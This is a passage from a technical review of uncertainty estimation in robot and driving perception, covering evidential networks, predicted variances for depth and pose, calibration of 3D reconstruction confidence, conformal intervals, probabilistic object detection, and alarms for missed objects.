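The penalty prevents this, but its weight, λ, determines how uncertain the network's output is. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and found the distribution with the lowest total loss for each of several values of λ. The table gives each distribution's entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty about the coin's probability and 9.97 for complete ignorance.

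| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After the same 1,000 tosses, the result ranges from complete certainty to near ignorance, depending on λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 has the same effect as discarding 99% of 100,000 tosses. In this example the uncertainty still falls with more data, but Bengs and colleagues point out that when the penalty applies separately to each training example, as in evidential networks, its influence does not fade as the dataset grows.

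The regression version has a related problem. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that very different values of ν and β can predict exactly the same distribution of depths. With α = 2, these three sets of outputs fit any training data equally well:

| ν | β | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation | Total standard deviation |
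|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.49 m | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.35 m | 0.35 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.10 m | 0.49 m | 0.50 m |

The data determine the total uncertainty but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. A smaller ν always reduces the penalty, so the full loss is minimized at ν = 0 whatever the data.

In practice, training stops before ν gets there. Meinert and colleagues found that large errors early in training push ν down faster, so the epistemic uncertainty mostly reflects how slowly the network learned each part of the data. That is a plausible sign of difficulty but not a measure of missing data. In their test on artificial data, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the network's aleatoric estimate never exceeded about 0.7.

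Later work suggests that these problems extend beyond those two losses. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no loss seems to reward correct epistemic uncertainty the way standard losses reward correct probabilities. Estimating that uncertainty requires some prior assumption about it, and the assumption affects the answer. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) shows that several evidential losses that look different are equivalent, so they have the same flaw.

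In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues drew 100 training sets from the same artificial source, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as the correct epistemic uncertainty against which to compare evidential networks. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this spread, especially where there were no training data, and varying λ from 0 to 0.5 did not fix it. The researchers describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget, because λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples.

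This standard is questionable because 100 networks of the same design can all make the same mistake, and Jürgens and colleagues do not claim that it is the true epistemic uncertainty. But their second experiment does not depend on it. They trained 40 evidential networks on the same 1,000 examples with different random starting weights. When the loss depended only on the average prediction, the amount of evidence varied widely between networks, as expected, because α values of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both predict 50% and have the same loss. A penalty reduced the variation considerably.

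### Whether the ranking is still useful

A robot that stops when a score exceeds a threshold needs failures to score higher than acceptable outputs, but it doesn't need the score to be a correct variance. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential networks do well at detecting unfamiliar images. Meinert and colleagues consider the method highly valuable when a system responds to high uncertainty by rejecting the output and handing over to a person. They also report that engineers had already used it in safety-critical applications after fairly simple tests.

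*ELLIPSE* recommends evidential networks for robots because they need only one pass, but speed doesn't ensure that their uncertainty ranks errors well. Amini and colleagues tested this ranking on depth estimation. When they removed the pixels with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the average error of the remaining pixels fell steadily. Their indoor network was also more uncertain on photographs of streets, about as reliably as an ensemble or dropout.

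The street test is easy because a street looks very different from a kitchen or bedroom. A delivery robot is more likely to meet a subtler change, such as a glass door in an ordinary corridor. The pixel test is closer to failure prediction, but it measures average error rather than the share of failures missed at a given tolerance. A method can lower the average error by removing many moderately wrong pixels while keeping a few that are off by several metres.

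Meinert and colleagues repeated the depth experiment to see which part of the uncertainty was useful. The original epistemic score nearly equaled the width of the whole predicted distribution, which they regard as mainly an estimate of noise. A score based on ν alone was less useful. The good ranking therefore does not show that the network had learned how much evidence it had. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for predicting failures.

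Training can also fail when an evidential network is very uncertain about an example. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) found that the signal that should correct the network then shrinks to zero, so the network stops learning from that example. The paper proposes an additional penalty to restore the signal.

### Using the score for alarms

An evidential score is most defensibly used as an alarm, with a threshold that engineers set on recorded failures. They need to set a new threshold even if they change only λ or the random starting weights. The choice of loss can also matter. Sensoy and colleagues found that a version based on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, produced excessively high evidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty methods, describes evidential learning with that cross-entropy loss, so a vacuity of 0.3 may mean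 different things in different papers.

The epistemic variance should not go directly into a formula for the chance of failure. The three sets of depth outputs above all predict the same distribution of depths, but with the epistemic variance, the bell-curve formula gives the chance of an error over 1 m as practically zero, 0.5% and 4%. With the total standard deviation, it gives 4.6% for all three. Calibrating the score on labelled outputs avoids this problem, but labels can be expensive. *ELLIPSE* notes that methods which keep adjusting their uncertainty during deployment need the true waypoints, which usually have to come from human annotators.

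Vacuity can also help select images for active learning, which only requires ranking them. Low vacuity is a much less reliable sign that an output is safe to act on, because a life-size poster of a person can produce as much evidence for a pedestrian as a real person.

A simpler alternative to an evidential network for depth is an ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance but no measure of evidence. When Meinert and colleagues trained one for longer, its variance became less well calibrated but better at separating indoor images from street scenes. They expect that a similar change explains much of the evidential network's good performance on this task.

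## Predicted variance as an error bound for depth and pose

A network with a variance head outputs an estimate μ and a variance σ² for each quantity it predicts, such as the depth at a pixel. Nix and Weigend described such networks in 1994, and Kendall and Gal used them to estimate depth from single photographs in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). Object detectors can have a similar output for the corners of their boxes. Unlike an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, a variance head takes almost no extra computation. How the network learned the variance determines whether it can be treated as a limit on the error, for example to conclude that a wall is 4 m away, give or take 0.6 m.

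### How a network learns a variance

For a pixel with true depth y, the training loss is

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting a large variance everywhere. In practice the network outputs log σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero. Training requires true depths but no uncertainty labels.

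The variance that minimises this loss is the average squared error. To see why, take all the training pixels that look alike to the network and let E be the average squared error of its estimates there. The average loss for these pixels is E/(2σ²) + ½ log σ², and its derivative with respect to σ² is

−E/(2σ⁴) + 1/(2σ²),

which is zero when σ² = E. If the errors are typically 0.3 m, so that E = 0.09 m², the average loss is −0.70 for σ = 0.3 m, −0.05 for σ = 0.9 m and 2.20 for σ = 0.1 m. Claiming a third of the true error therefore costs much more than claiming three times the true error.

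Researchers usually call σ² aleatoric, but E includes the network's avoidable errors as well as noise in the data. It includes those errors only as they occur on the training images, where they are usually smaller than on new images. When Kendall and Gal trained on a quarter of an outdoor dataset rather than all of it, the root-mean-square error on test images rose from 3.87 to 5.76, but the average predicted variance rose only from 0.485 to 0.506. On indoor photographs, which looked nothing like the training data, the network trained on the full dataset predicted a slightly smaller variance than on the outdoor test images, 0.461. The variance predicted by Meinert and colleagues' network helped separate indoor images from street scenes, so a variance head can react to unfamiliar images, but the loss doesn't train it to.

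### Why estimates for hard examples can stay poor

The gradient of the loss with respect to the estimate determines how strongly training corrects it:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ².

Suppose a network's depth prediction is off by 0.1 m on a textured floor, where σ = 0.1 m, and by 2 m on a glass table, where σ = 2 m. The gradient of the loss with respect to predicted depth is 10 for the floor pixel and 0.5 for the table pixel, so it is 20 times larger for the pixel that is already nearly right. With an ordinary squared-error loss, it would be 20 times larger for the table pixel.

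Kendall and Gal consider this an advantage because it limits the damage from wrong labels. Adding the variance head reduced their average relative depth error on the outdoor dataset from 0.167 to 0.149. The root-mean-square error, which depends mostly on the largest errors, stayed at about 3.9.

The loss doesn't distinguish noisy examples from examples that are merely hard to learn. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine curve with almost no noise. It first learned roughly a straight line and modeled the remaining error as variance. Where the fit then improved, the predicted variance shrank and the gradients grew, so the poorly fitted parts had less and less influence on training. After 10 million updates the network still had not learned the whole curve, while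 a network with a squared-error loss needed only 100,000. In a simulated task, predicting how objects move, the network effectively ignored the most important examples, the ones with physical interactions.

As a remedy, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treat this factor as a constant when they compute the gradient, which becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2−2β).

Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and with β = 1 the estimate learns as it would with squared error. They recommend starting with β = 0.5, which gives the floor and the table in the example the same influence. For a simulated robot arm that moves objects, this setting reduced the prediction error by 41%. On indoor depth images it reduced the error by less than 2%, and the log likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50, so the predicted distributions fitted the true depths worse. The remedy therefore seems much more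 useful for learning dynamics than for estimating depth.

### Depth from a single camera

*On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020) compared 11 uncertainty methods on KITTI for networks that learn depth without depth labels. Training uses the predicted depth to reconstruct one image from another taken at a different position, and the loss is the difference between the real and reconstructed images. The variance head learns to predict this difference instead of the depth error.

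To score a method, the researchers removed the most uncertain pixels in steps of 2% and measured the error of the rest. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much of the best possible improvement each method achieved. Removing pixels at random would score 0%, and removing those with the largest errors first would score 100%.

| Method | Trained on stereo pairs | Trained on video from one camera |
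|---|---|---|
| Variance head | 72% | 26% |
| Variance head with self-teaching | 49% | 39% |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 30% | −23% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −54% | 27% |
| Ensemble of variance heads | 75% | 25% |

With stereo pairs, the distance between the two camera positions is known, so a bad reconstruction usually means a wrong depth. With a single moving camera, the network also has to estimate the camera's movement, so a bad reconstruction can come from an error in either depth or movement. Self-teaching avoids this problem by training a second network, with a variance head, on the depth maps of the first. However, the second network also learns the first one's consistent mistakes and predicts a small variance for them. The ensemble may have performed poorly partly because each member was trained on only a quarter of the images.

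These scores measure only how the variances rank the pixels, not how large the variances are. *MonoProb* (2023), a later method for the same task, is designed to predict an uncertainty equal to the expected error, and it adds metrics for the absolute size of that uncertainty.

### Covariances for a robot's position

A robot that tracks its own movement estimates six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. The variance becomes a 6 × 6 covariance matrix Σ, which also describes errors that tend to occur together, such as turning too far and drifting sideways. With e as the vector of six errors, the loss is

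L = ½ eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e + ½ log det Σ.

The robot uses these covariances to combine its sensors' estimates. Suppose the wheels give a distance traveled of 1.00 m, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the camera gives 1.20 m, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Weighting each by 1/σ² gives 1.16 m. If motion blur has increased the camera's true standard deviation to 0.20 m, the correct weighting gives 1.04 m. Understating the camera's standard deviation therefore harms the combined estimate even when the other sensor is working well.

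In *Learning Covariances for Estimation with Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, Qadri, Manchester and Kaess (2023) learned covariances by searching for the ones that gave the best tracking. Their method tracked robots more accurately on new trajectories than the methods they compared it with. *Joint State and Noise Covariance Estimation* (2025) instead estimates the noise covariance together with the robot's state. It cites a similar method that improved the accuracy of camera pose estimates by 2% to 34% over a fixed covariance.

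Better tracking doesn't show that the covariances have the right size. Multiplying all of them by four would leave the weights and the combined estimate unchanged but double the reported standard deviation. The loss above does penalise covariances of the wrong size. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) uses this loss to train a state estimator that outputs the covariance of its own errors, though the estimator is not specific to vision.

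### Confidence maps of 3D reconstruction models

Recent networks reconstruct a whole scene from ordinary photographs in one pass. VGGT, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VGGT*, takes up to hundreds of images and outputs camera positions, depth maps and 3D points within seconds. It also outputs a confidence C for every pixel. Wang and colleagues call this output aleatoric uncertainty, although larger values mean greater confidence. The core of the loss comes from an earlier network called DUSt3R:

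C e − α log C,

where e is the distance between the predicted and true points and α is a constant. The loss is smallest when C equals α divided by the average error, so α/C is a predicted average error and not a variance or a standard deviation. The software computes C as 1 plus an exponential, which is always above 1, so the predicted error can never exceed α, however wrong the point is.

*Trust It or Not* (2026) argues that such confidence values have no probabilistic meaning and replaces them with an evidential output. But many systems already use the values directly. Some discard points below a fixed confidence threshold, and one converts the confidence into a standard deviation for depth.

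In *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested VGGT on 15 laboratory scenes of small objects. They first removed points with a confidence below 2, then treated the less confident half of the remaining points as uncertain. If an error of more than 1 mm counts as a failure and an uncertain point counts as an alarm, the alarms missed 39% of failures among VGGT's direct 3D points and 46% among points computed from its depth maps. Random alarms on half of the points would miss 50%. The initial filter had probably removed some of the easiest failures to detect, so VGGT's confidence is likely to be more useful than these figures suggest. The researchers suspect that the depth-based points did worse mainly because computing them requires the camera positions, for which VGGT outputs no uncertainty. VGGT also assigned high uncertainty to the windows of a model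 house, although they had no real glass and it reconstructed them almost as well as the rest.

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, covering seven models on 13 datasets. Within an image, the rank correlation between predicted and actual error was typically 0.43, so the confidence ranked errors moderately well. However, the actual error was 2.4 times the predicted error in the median case. The table gives the ratio of actual to predicted error, which should be 1, and the share of points inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them.

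| Model | Ratio at lowest confidence | Ratio at highest confidence | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 1.3 | 3.2 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 1.7 | 3.2 | 50% |
| CUT3R | 2.0 | 7.6 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 2.3 | 6.1 | 40% |
| MASt3R | 2.1 | 15.2 | 29% |
| StreamVGGT, compared with its teacher | 1.3 | 1.0 | 90% |

The errors exceeded the predictions most where the models were most confident, which is where a robot is most likely to act without checking. StreamVGGT's errors were 2.2 times as large as predicted when measured against the true positions. It looks well calibrated only when compared with the outputs of the model that supervised its training. Deng and colleagues do not report coverage for VGGT because its value of α is not public.

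Longer training would not fix the overconfidence. When Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output for DUSt3R, it was well calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on others. This is expected if the loss fits the predictions to the errors on training data. Other designs were also miscalibrated. Marigold, a depth model, derives its uncertainty from the disagreement among ten sampled predictions, and its 90% intervals contained only 17% to 41% of the true values. UniDepth v2 predicts its error directly and overstated it by a factor of 3 to 34.

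### A variance, an interval and a bound

A variance is an average squared error. A probability interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. A guaranteed bound is a limit that no error exceeds if certain conditions hold. Stereo geometry can provide such a bound. For two cameras 12 cm apart with a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 4 m away appears 21 pixels further left in one image than in the other. If the matching is never off by more than half a pixel, the true distance is between 3.91 and 4.10 m. The bound no longer holds if the software matches the wrong point, and we can't detect that mistake from the geometry alone.

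Suppose a network outputs a depth of 4.0 m with σ = 0.2 m, and an engineer uses the three-sigma interval, from 3.4 to 4.6 m. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and σ is correct, the interval contains the true depth 99.7% of the time.

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often large errors occur, even without assuming a bell curve. An error of at least 0.6 m has a square of at least 0.36 m². If such errors make up a share p of all cases, they contribute at least 0.36p to the average squared error, which is 0.04 m². So p is at most 1/9, and the interval contains the true depth at least 88.9% of the time. For this bound to guarantee 99.7%, the interval would have to extend about 3.7 m in each direction, from 0.3 to 7.7 m, which would be useless for driving.

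Depth errors often don't follow a bell curve. At the edge of a pole, a network may get the depth almost exactly right 99% of the time, but the other 1% of the time it returns the depth of the wall 2 m behind. The average squared error is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 m², so σ = 0.2 m is correct. The 3σ interval then misses 1% of the time, instead of the 0.3% expected for a bell curve, and each miss is an error of ten standard deviations.

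Both calculations also require the correct σ. If the true standard deviation is 2.4 times as large, or 0.48 m, the same interval contains the true depth 79% of the time for normally distributed errors, and Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 36%.

Conformal prediction avoids both assumptions by using recorded errors. The engineer takes one random pixel from each of 999 held-out scenes, divides each depth error by the predicted σ and sorts the ratios. For 99.7% coverage, the multiplier is the ratio in position 0.997 × (999 + 1) = 997. Suppose only 95% of the ratios are below 3, and the ratio in position 997 is 5.5. The new interval is 4.0 ± 5.5 × 0.2 m, or 2.9 to 5.1 m.

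| Interval | What it assumes | Chance of containing the true depth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 to 4.6 m | Bell curve and correct σ | 99.7% |
| 3.4 to 4.6 m | Correct σ | At least 88.9% |
| 0.3 to 7.7 m | Correct σ | At least 99.7% |
| 2.9 to 5.1 m | New scenes come from the same source as the held-out ones | At least 99.7% on average |

The method works because a new scene's ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the old ones, so it has a 99.7% chance of falling in the first 997. This is true even if σ is badly wrong, although a poor σ makes the intervals wider than necessary. Coverage of 99.7% requires at least 333 scenes, because with fewer, the required position would be beyond the largest recorded ratio. Engineers can set alarm thresholds in a similar way.

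### Average coverage and coverage in one scene

The conformal guarantee applies to a randomly chosen scene, not to each scene. If a 90% interval contains the true depth 98% of the time in 90 ordinary rooms and 18% of the time in 10 rooms with glass walls, the average is still 90%. But for a robot that works only in one of the glass rooms, the interval contains the true depth just 18% of the time.

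Deng and colleagues measured how large this problem is. They corrected the predicted errors with a power law,

new prediction = e^c × (old prediction)^b,

and fitted c and b on half of each dataset's scenes. On the other half, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true points contained 90.5%. But only about a third of the individual scenes had coverage between 85% and 95%. Four conformal refinements that gave more weight to similar-looking frames did no better. When the researchers scaled the predictions using each scene's own true errors, 87% of scenes were within the range, but a robot doesn't have those errors. The same confidence goes with larger errors in some scenes than in others, and they could not establish whether anything visible in a scene reveals which kind it is.

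Treating each scene as a single observation can give a guarantee about whole scenes. For each held-out scene, the engineer finds the smallest multiplier that makes the interval cover 90% of the pixels, then chooses one large enough for 90% of scenes. With nine held-out scenes, this is the largest of the nine multipliers. The interval then has at least a 90% chance of covering at least 90% of the pixels in a new scene from the same source. Millions of pixels from a few scenes cannot replace more scenes, because pixels from one scene share a camera, a depth range and often the same errors.

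None of these guarantees holds if the new scenes come from a different source. Suppose the robot in the depth example moves to a building where its errors are twice as large but its predicted σ stays the same, as σ nearly did in Kendall and Gal's indoor test. An interval of ±5.5σ then covers only what ±2.75σ covered before, which was less than 95%, so it misses the true depth more than 15 times as often as guaranteed.

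Deng and colleagues tested such a change by applying constants fitted on 12 datasets to a thirteenth. For MASt3R, the least well calibrated model, this reduced the typical mismatch between predicted and actual errors from a factor of 5.7 to 2.2. Refitting the constants on a few labelled scenes from the new dataset reduced it to 1.2. A team moving a robot to a new site can therefore gain a lot from first measuring true depths in a few places there.

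## Uncertainty about where an object is, and about objects never detected

A depth network can return a variance for every pixel, but an object detector can estimate uncertainty only for the boxes it returns. A good uncertainty estimate can show that a detected pedestrian may be half a metre from the box's position, but the robot gets no such estimate for a pedestrian the detector missed.

### Boxes with uncertain corners

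Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, defined a task in which every detection has a probability for each class and a bell curve for the position of its top-left and bottom-right corners. The bell curves determine the probability P that a given pixel lies inside the box. If only the left and right edges are uncertain, with mean positions a and b and standard deviation σ, a pixel in column x has

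P(x) = Φ((x − a) / σ) · Φ((b − x) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Their Probability-based Detection Quality (PDQ) score compares these probabilities with the true object. The spatial quality is

Q_S = exp(−L_FG − L_BG).

L_FG is the average of −log P over the object's pixels. L_BG is the sum of −log(1 − P) over the pixels outside the true box, divided by the number of object pixels. The label quality Q_L is the probability that the detector gives to the true class. A matched detection and object score √(Q_S · Q_L), and the score for a whole test set is

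PDQ = (sum of the matched scores) / (matches + missed objects + false detections).

Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. The detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 80% and places a box of the right size 4 pixels too far to the right. The result depends on the standard deviation the detector reports for the left and right edges.

| Reported standard deviation | Spatial quality | Score for the match |
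|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1 pixel | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 4 pixels | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 12 pixels | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The box has an IoU of 0.82 with the true box, so an ordinary test would count it as correct in every row. PDQ is highest when the reported standard deviation is close to the actual error. If the detector finds three of four such pedestrians and adds one false detection, its PDQ is 3 × 0.75 / 5 = 0.45 if it reports a standard deviation of 4 pixels and 0.02 if it reports none.

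The very low score in the first row depends on the probability assigned to pixels outside the box. Hall and colleagues set it to 10⁻¹⁴ for ordinary detectors, which report no spread, because a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. With 1% outside the box and 99% inside, the match would score 0.56 instead of 0.04. They describe PDQ as having no tunable parameters, but this choice strongly affects how low ordinary detectors score.

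On 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the detector YOLOv3 had a label quality of 95.8% and a spatial quality of 6.2%. Hall and colleagues also modified a Faster R-CNN. Such detectors propose many overlapping boxes for each object and keep only the most confident one. The modified version used the spread of the discarded boxes as its uncertainty. PDQ rose from 11.9% to 28.4%, but the number of missed objects also rose, from 12,258 to 13,347 out of 36,781.

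PDQ can also reward overconfidence about the class. If a detector places its boxes perfectly and chooses the right one of two classes 90% of the time, reporting a probability of 90% gives an expected score of 0.9 × √0.9 + 0.1 × √0.1 = 0.885. Reporting 99% raises it to 0.905. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, report that competition entrants raised their PDQ by replacing the class probabilities with complete certainty. They also found that a box 15 pixels too small on every side can have a higher spatial quality than one 14 pixels too large. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that PDQ has no straightforward extension to 3D boxes.

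### Grouping boxes from repeated passes

Monte Carlo dropout is one way to obtain the spread. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) applied it to the SSD detector in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*. In one image, a single pass returned 9 detections and 42 passes returned 393. The software sorted these boxes into 29 groups, using a minimum IoU of 0.95. The average class probabilities in a group give the label uncertainty, and the covariance of its box coordinates gives the spatial uncertainty.

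On 30,000 rendered indoor images, 42 passes found some objects that a single pass missed, raising recall from 16.5% to 27.8% when each detector used the threshold with its best F1 score. However, the number of unknown objects that the detector labelled as something familiar also rose, from 18,331 to 32,034. With a stricter limit on uncertainty, ten passes matched the ordinary detector's F1 score and produced 8,225 such errors. Each pass took 0.05 seconds, so 42 passes would take 2.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m.

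*Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) compared rules for grouping detections. The best rule again required an IoU of 0.95, and also the same most likely class. The paper averaged the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong detections accepted at the best threshold. This average was 17.5% with the best rule and 21.6% for ordinary SSD.

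Such a strict rule works well for rejecting wrong detections, but it limits how much spatial uncertainty a group can show. Two boxes 40 pixels wide have an IoU below 0.95 if one is shifted 2 pixels sideways, so boxes that disagree by more than about a pixel usually end up in different groups. A pedestrian's box could be 4 pixels off even though its group has a standard deviation below 1 pixel. Miller and colleagues note that badly placed boxes can have low spatial uncertainty under these rules. Hall and colleagues found that an IoU threshold of 0.7 worked better when they tested dropout with PDQ.

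### Training a detector to predict its box errors

Most detectors with a variance head for the box corners train it with the Gaussian likelihood loss. Harakeh and Waslander compared this loss with the energy score. For many boxes drawn from the predicted distribution, the energy score is their average distance from the true box minus half their average distance from each other.

The two measures can rank detectors differently. Suppose the errors of one box edge follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The table gives the average loss for three reported values, where lower is better.

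| Reported standard deviation | Likelihood loss | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 pixels | 5.00 | 2.62 |
| 4 pixels | 1.89 | 2.26 |
| 12 pixels | 2.54 | 3.32 |

The likelihood loss and the energy score both give their best score to a detector that reports the correct value. But the likelihood loss ranks the detector that reports 12 pixels above the one that reports 1.3 pixels, while the energy score ranks them in the opposite order.

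Harakeh and Waslander found the same kind of reversal in real detectors when they trained DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with each loss. With the likelihood loss, DETR predicted wide distributions for both good and bad boxes. Switching to the energy score reduced the calibration error of its box positions from 0.051 to 0.007 and raised its mAP from 37.1% to 40.0%. RetinaNet's calibration also improved, while Faster R-CNN's hardly changed. They link this difference to the training boxes, because DETR learns from many more boxes that overlap the object poorly than Faster R-CNN does. On correct detections in altered images, the DETR trained with the likelihood loss had a better likelihood but a much worse energy score than the one trained with the energy score.

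They recommend training with the energy score because correct detections outnumber badly placed boxes by at least two to one. This choice is less obvious for a safety monitor, because the wide distributions from likelihood training scored better on both measures for the badly placed boxes, those with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. In RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, predicted uncertainty also fell as boxes got worse below an IoU of about 0.5, so the worst boxes could look more reliable than mediocre ones.

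### Which box errors affect braking

Whether a box error matters for braking depends on its direction. Suppose a camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and estimates a pedestrian's distance from the bottom edge of the box. The distance in metres is 1,500 divided by the number of pixels between that edge and the horizon. At 30 m, the edge is 50 pixels below the horizon. An error of 4 pixels then has these effects:

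| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Bottom edge too high | Estimated distance 32.6 m, so the car brakes late |
| Bottom edge too low | Estimated distance 27.8 m, so the car brakes early |
| Top edge wrong | None |
| Box too far left or right | Position wrong by 0.12 m, which matters only at the edge of the car's path |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 28.2 m to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². If it reacts when a pedestrian's estimated distance is 30 m, but the bottom edge of the bounding box is 4 pixels too high, the pedestrian is only 27.8 m away and the car would hit them at about 8 km/h. If the detector reported a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the planner could allow for an edge two standard deviations (8 pixels) lower and assume a distance of 25.9 m. PDQ doesn't distinguish errors that cause late braking from errors that cause early braking, because a box shifted up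 by 4 pixels scores the same as one shifted down by 4.

Missing an object can leave a car with far less room to stop than misplacing its box. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Tracking software keeps track of the vehicle through short gaps but loses it after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second and 60 km/h, the car would travel 23 m during those 14 frames. One missed frame is harmless here because the tracker fills the gap, but it can't do so if the detector has never found the vehicle.

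### Looking for traces of a missed object

A detector can miss fewer objects if it accepts less confident boxes. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) tested this with a traffic-sign detector that missed 25% of signs in clear images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Bringing the miss rate back to about 25% in rain or fog would have required accepting every box the detector proposed, however low its score.

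They built an alarm that uses the detector's internal activations instead. When the detector misses a sign, some of its activations are usually still high at the sign's location. The alarm finds regions with high activations where the detector has reported nothing, and records the highest activation in each of 4,640 channels. A small classifier then predicts whether the region contains a missed sign. In training, a region counted as a missed sign if its IoU with a labelled sign was at least 0.5. The table gives the share of alerts that were correct when the alarm caught 80% of the missed signs.

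| Test images | Clear | Simulated rain | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian signs | 90% | 89% | 77% |
| German signs | 91% | 83% | 79% |

The alarm learned only from Belgian images but transferred well to another country's roads. On the clear Belgian images, a separate image classifier that checked the detector's rejected boxes reached only 49%, so using the activations worked much better than classifying the same patches again.

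The 80% recall seems to cover only the missed signs that left a region of high activation. If 70% of missed signs left one, the alarm would catch 56% of all missed signs. The signs that left no such region are the most complete failures, because the detector barely responded to them. Comparisons across time or between stereo cameras can find some of them, but only if the detector finds the object in another image.

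### Alarms for the whole scene

A scene-level predictor estimates whether the detector has missed anything, using signs of difficulty such as clutter or sparse sensor data. It can therefore raise an alarm even if the missed object left no trace of its own, but it can't locate the object. Predictors of a frame's average detection quality work similarly, but a single missed object may barely change the average.

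In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a scene-level alarm on CenterPoint, a 3D lidar detector. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car, which happened in 15% of the test frames. Their monitor summarises two of the detector's layers over four frames, covering 1.5 seconds. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one frame.

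The detector's confidence did worse than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame. Confidence can therefore be misleading in busy scenes, where a miss is most likely.

When the monitor was set to catch 80% of the failing frames, it also raised false alarms on 50% of the others. When it was set to catch 95%, it raised false alarms on 76%. At the 80% setting, an alarm raises the probability of a missed object from 15% to only 22%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 7%. Yatbaz and colleagues consider the monitor a supplement to other evidence, not a safety mechanism by itself. Their tolerance is also loose for braking, since a pedestrian counts as detected if the predicted position is within 3 m of the true one.

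*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports much better results for predicting when a detector has missed people in photographs. The monitor compares the activations of the detector YOLOv8 with the output of DINO, a large vision model trained without labels. It turns each into a vector of 64 numbers and raises an alarm if the angle between the two vectors is too large. The monitor was trained on images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone. On COCO, its area under the ROC curve was 0.929. With the monitor set to a false alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

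The detector still missed more than one in seven people in the accepted images. It has more chances to miss someone in a photograph with more people, so the monitor may partly be detecting crowds. Zimmermann and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the monitor with a simple count of boxes, but they did not.

The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In bad weather, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar types of image, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which contradicts its own results. The monitor has to run DINO on every image it checks, and the researchers did not measure the delay this adds.

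A second detector can supply the location that a scene-level alarm lacks. *FOMO-3D* (2026) combines lidar with an open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects in camera images from written descriptions. In one published example, the lidar-only detector missed an adult and a construction worker, and the combined system found both. In another, the open-vocabulary detector detected the same construction workers several times, and the combined system kept some of the duplicates. The system is meant to improve detection, but a team could also raise an alarm wherever the second detector finds a person and the first does not. Duplicates would matter less for such an alarm than for a list of objects, because several boxes around one missed worker still mark the right place.

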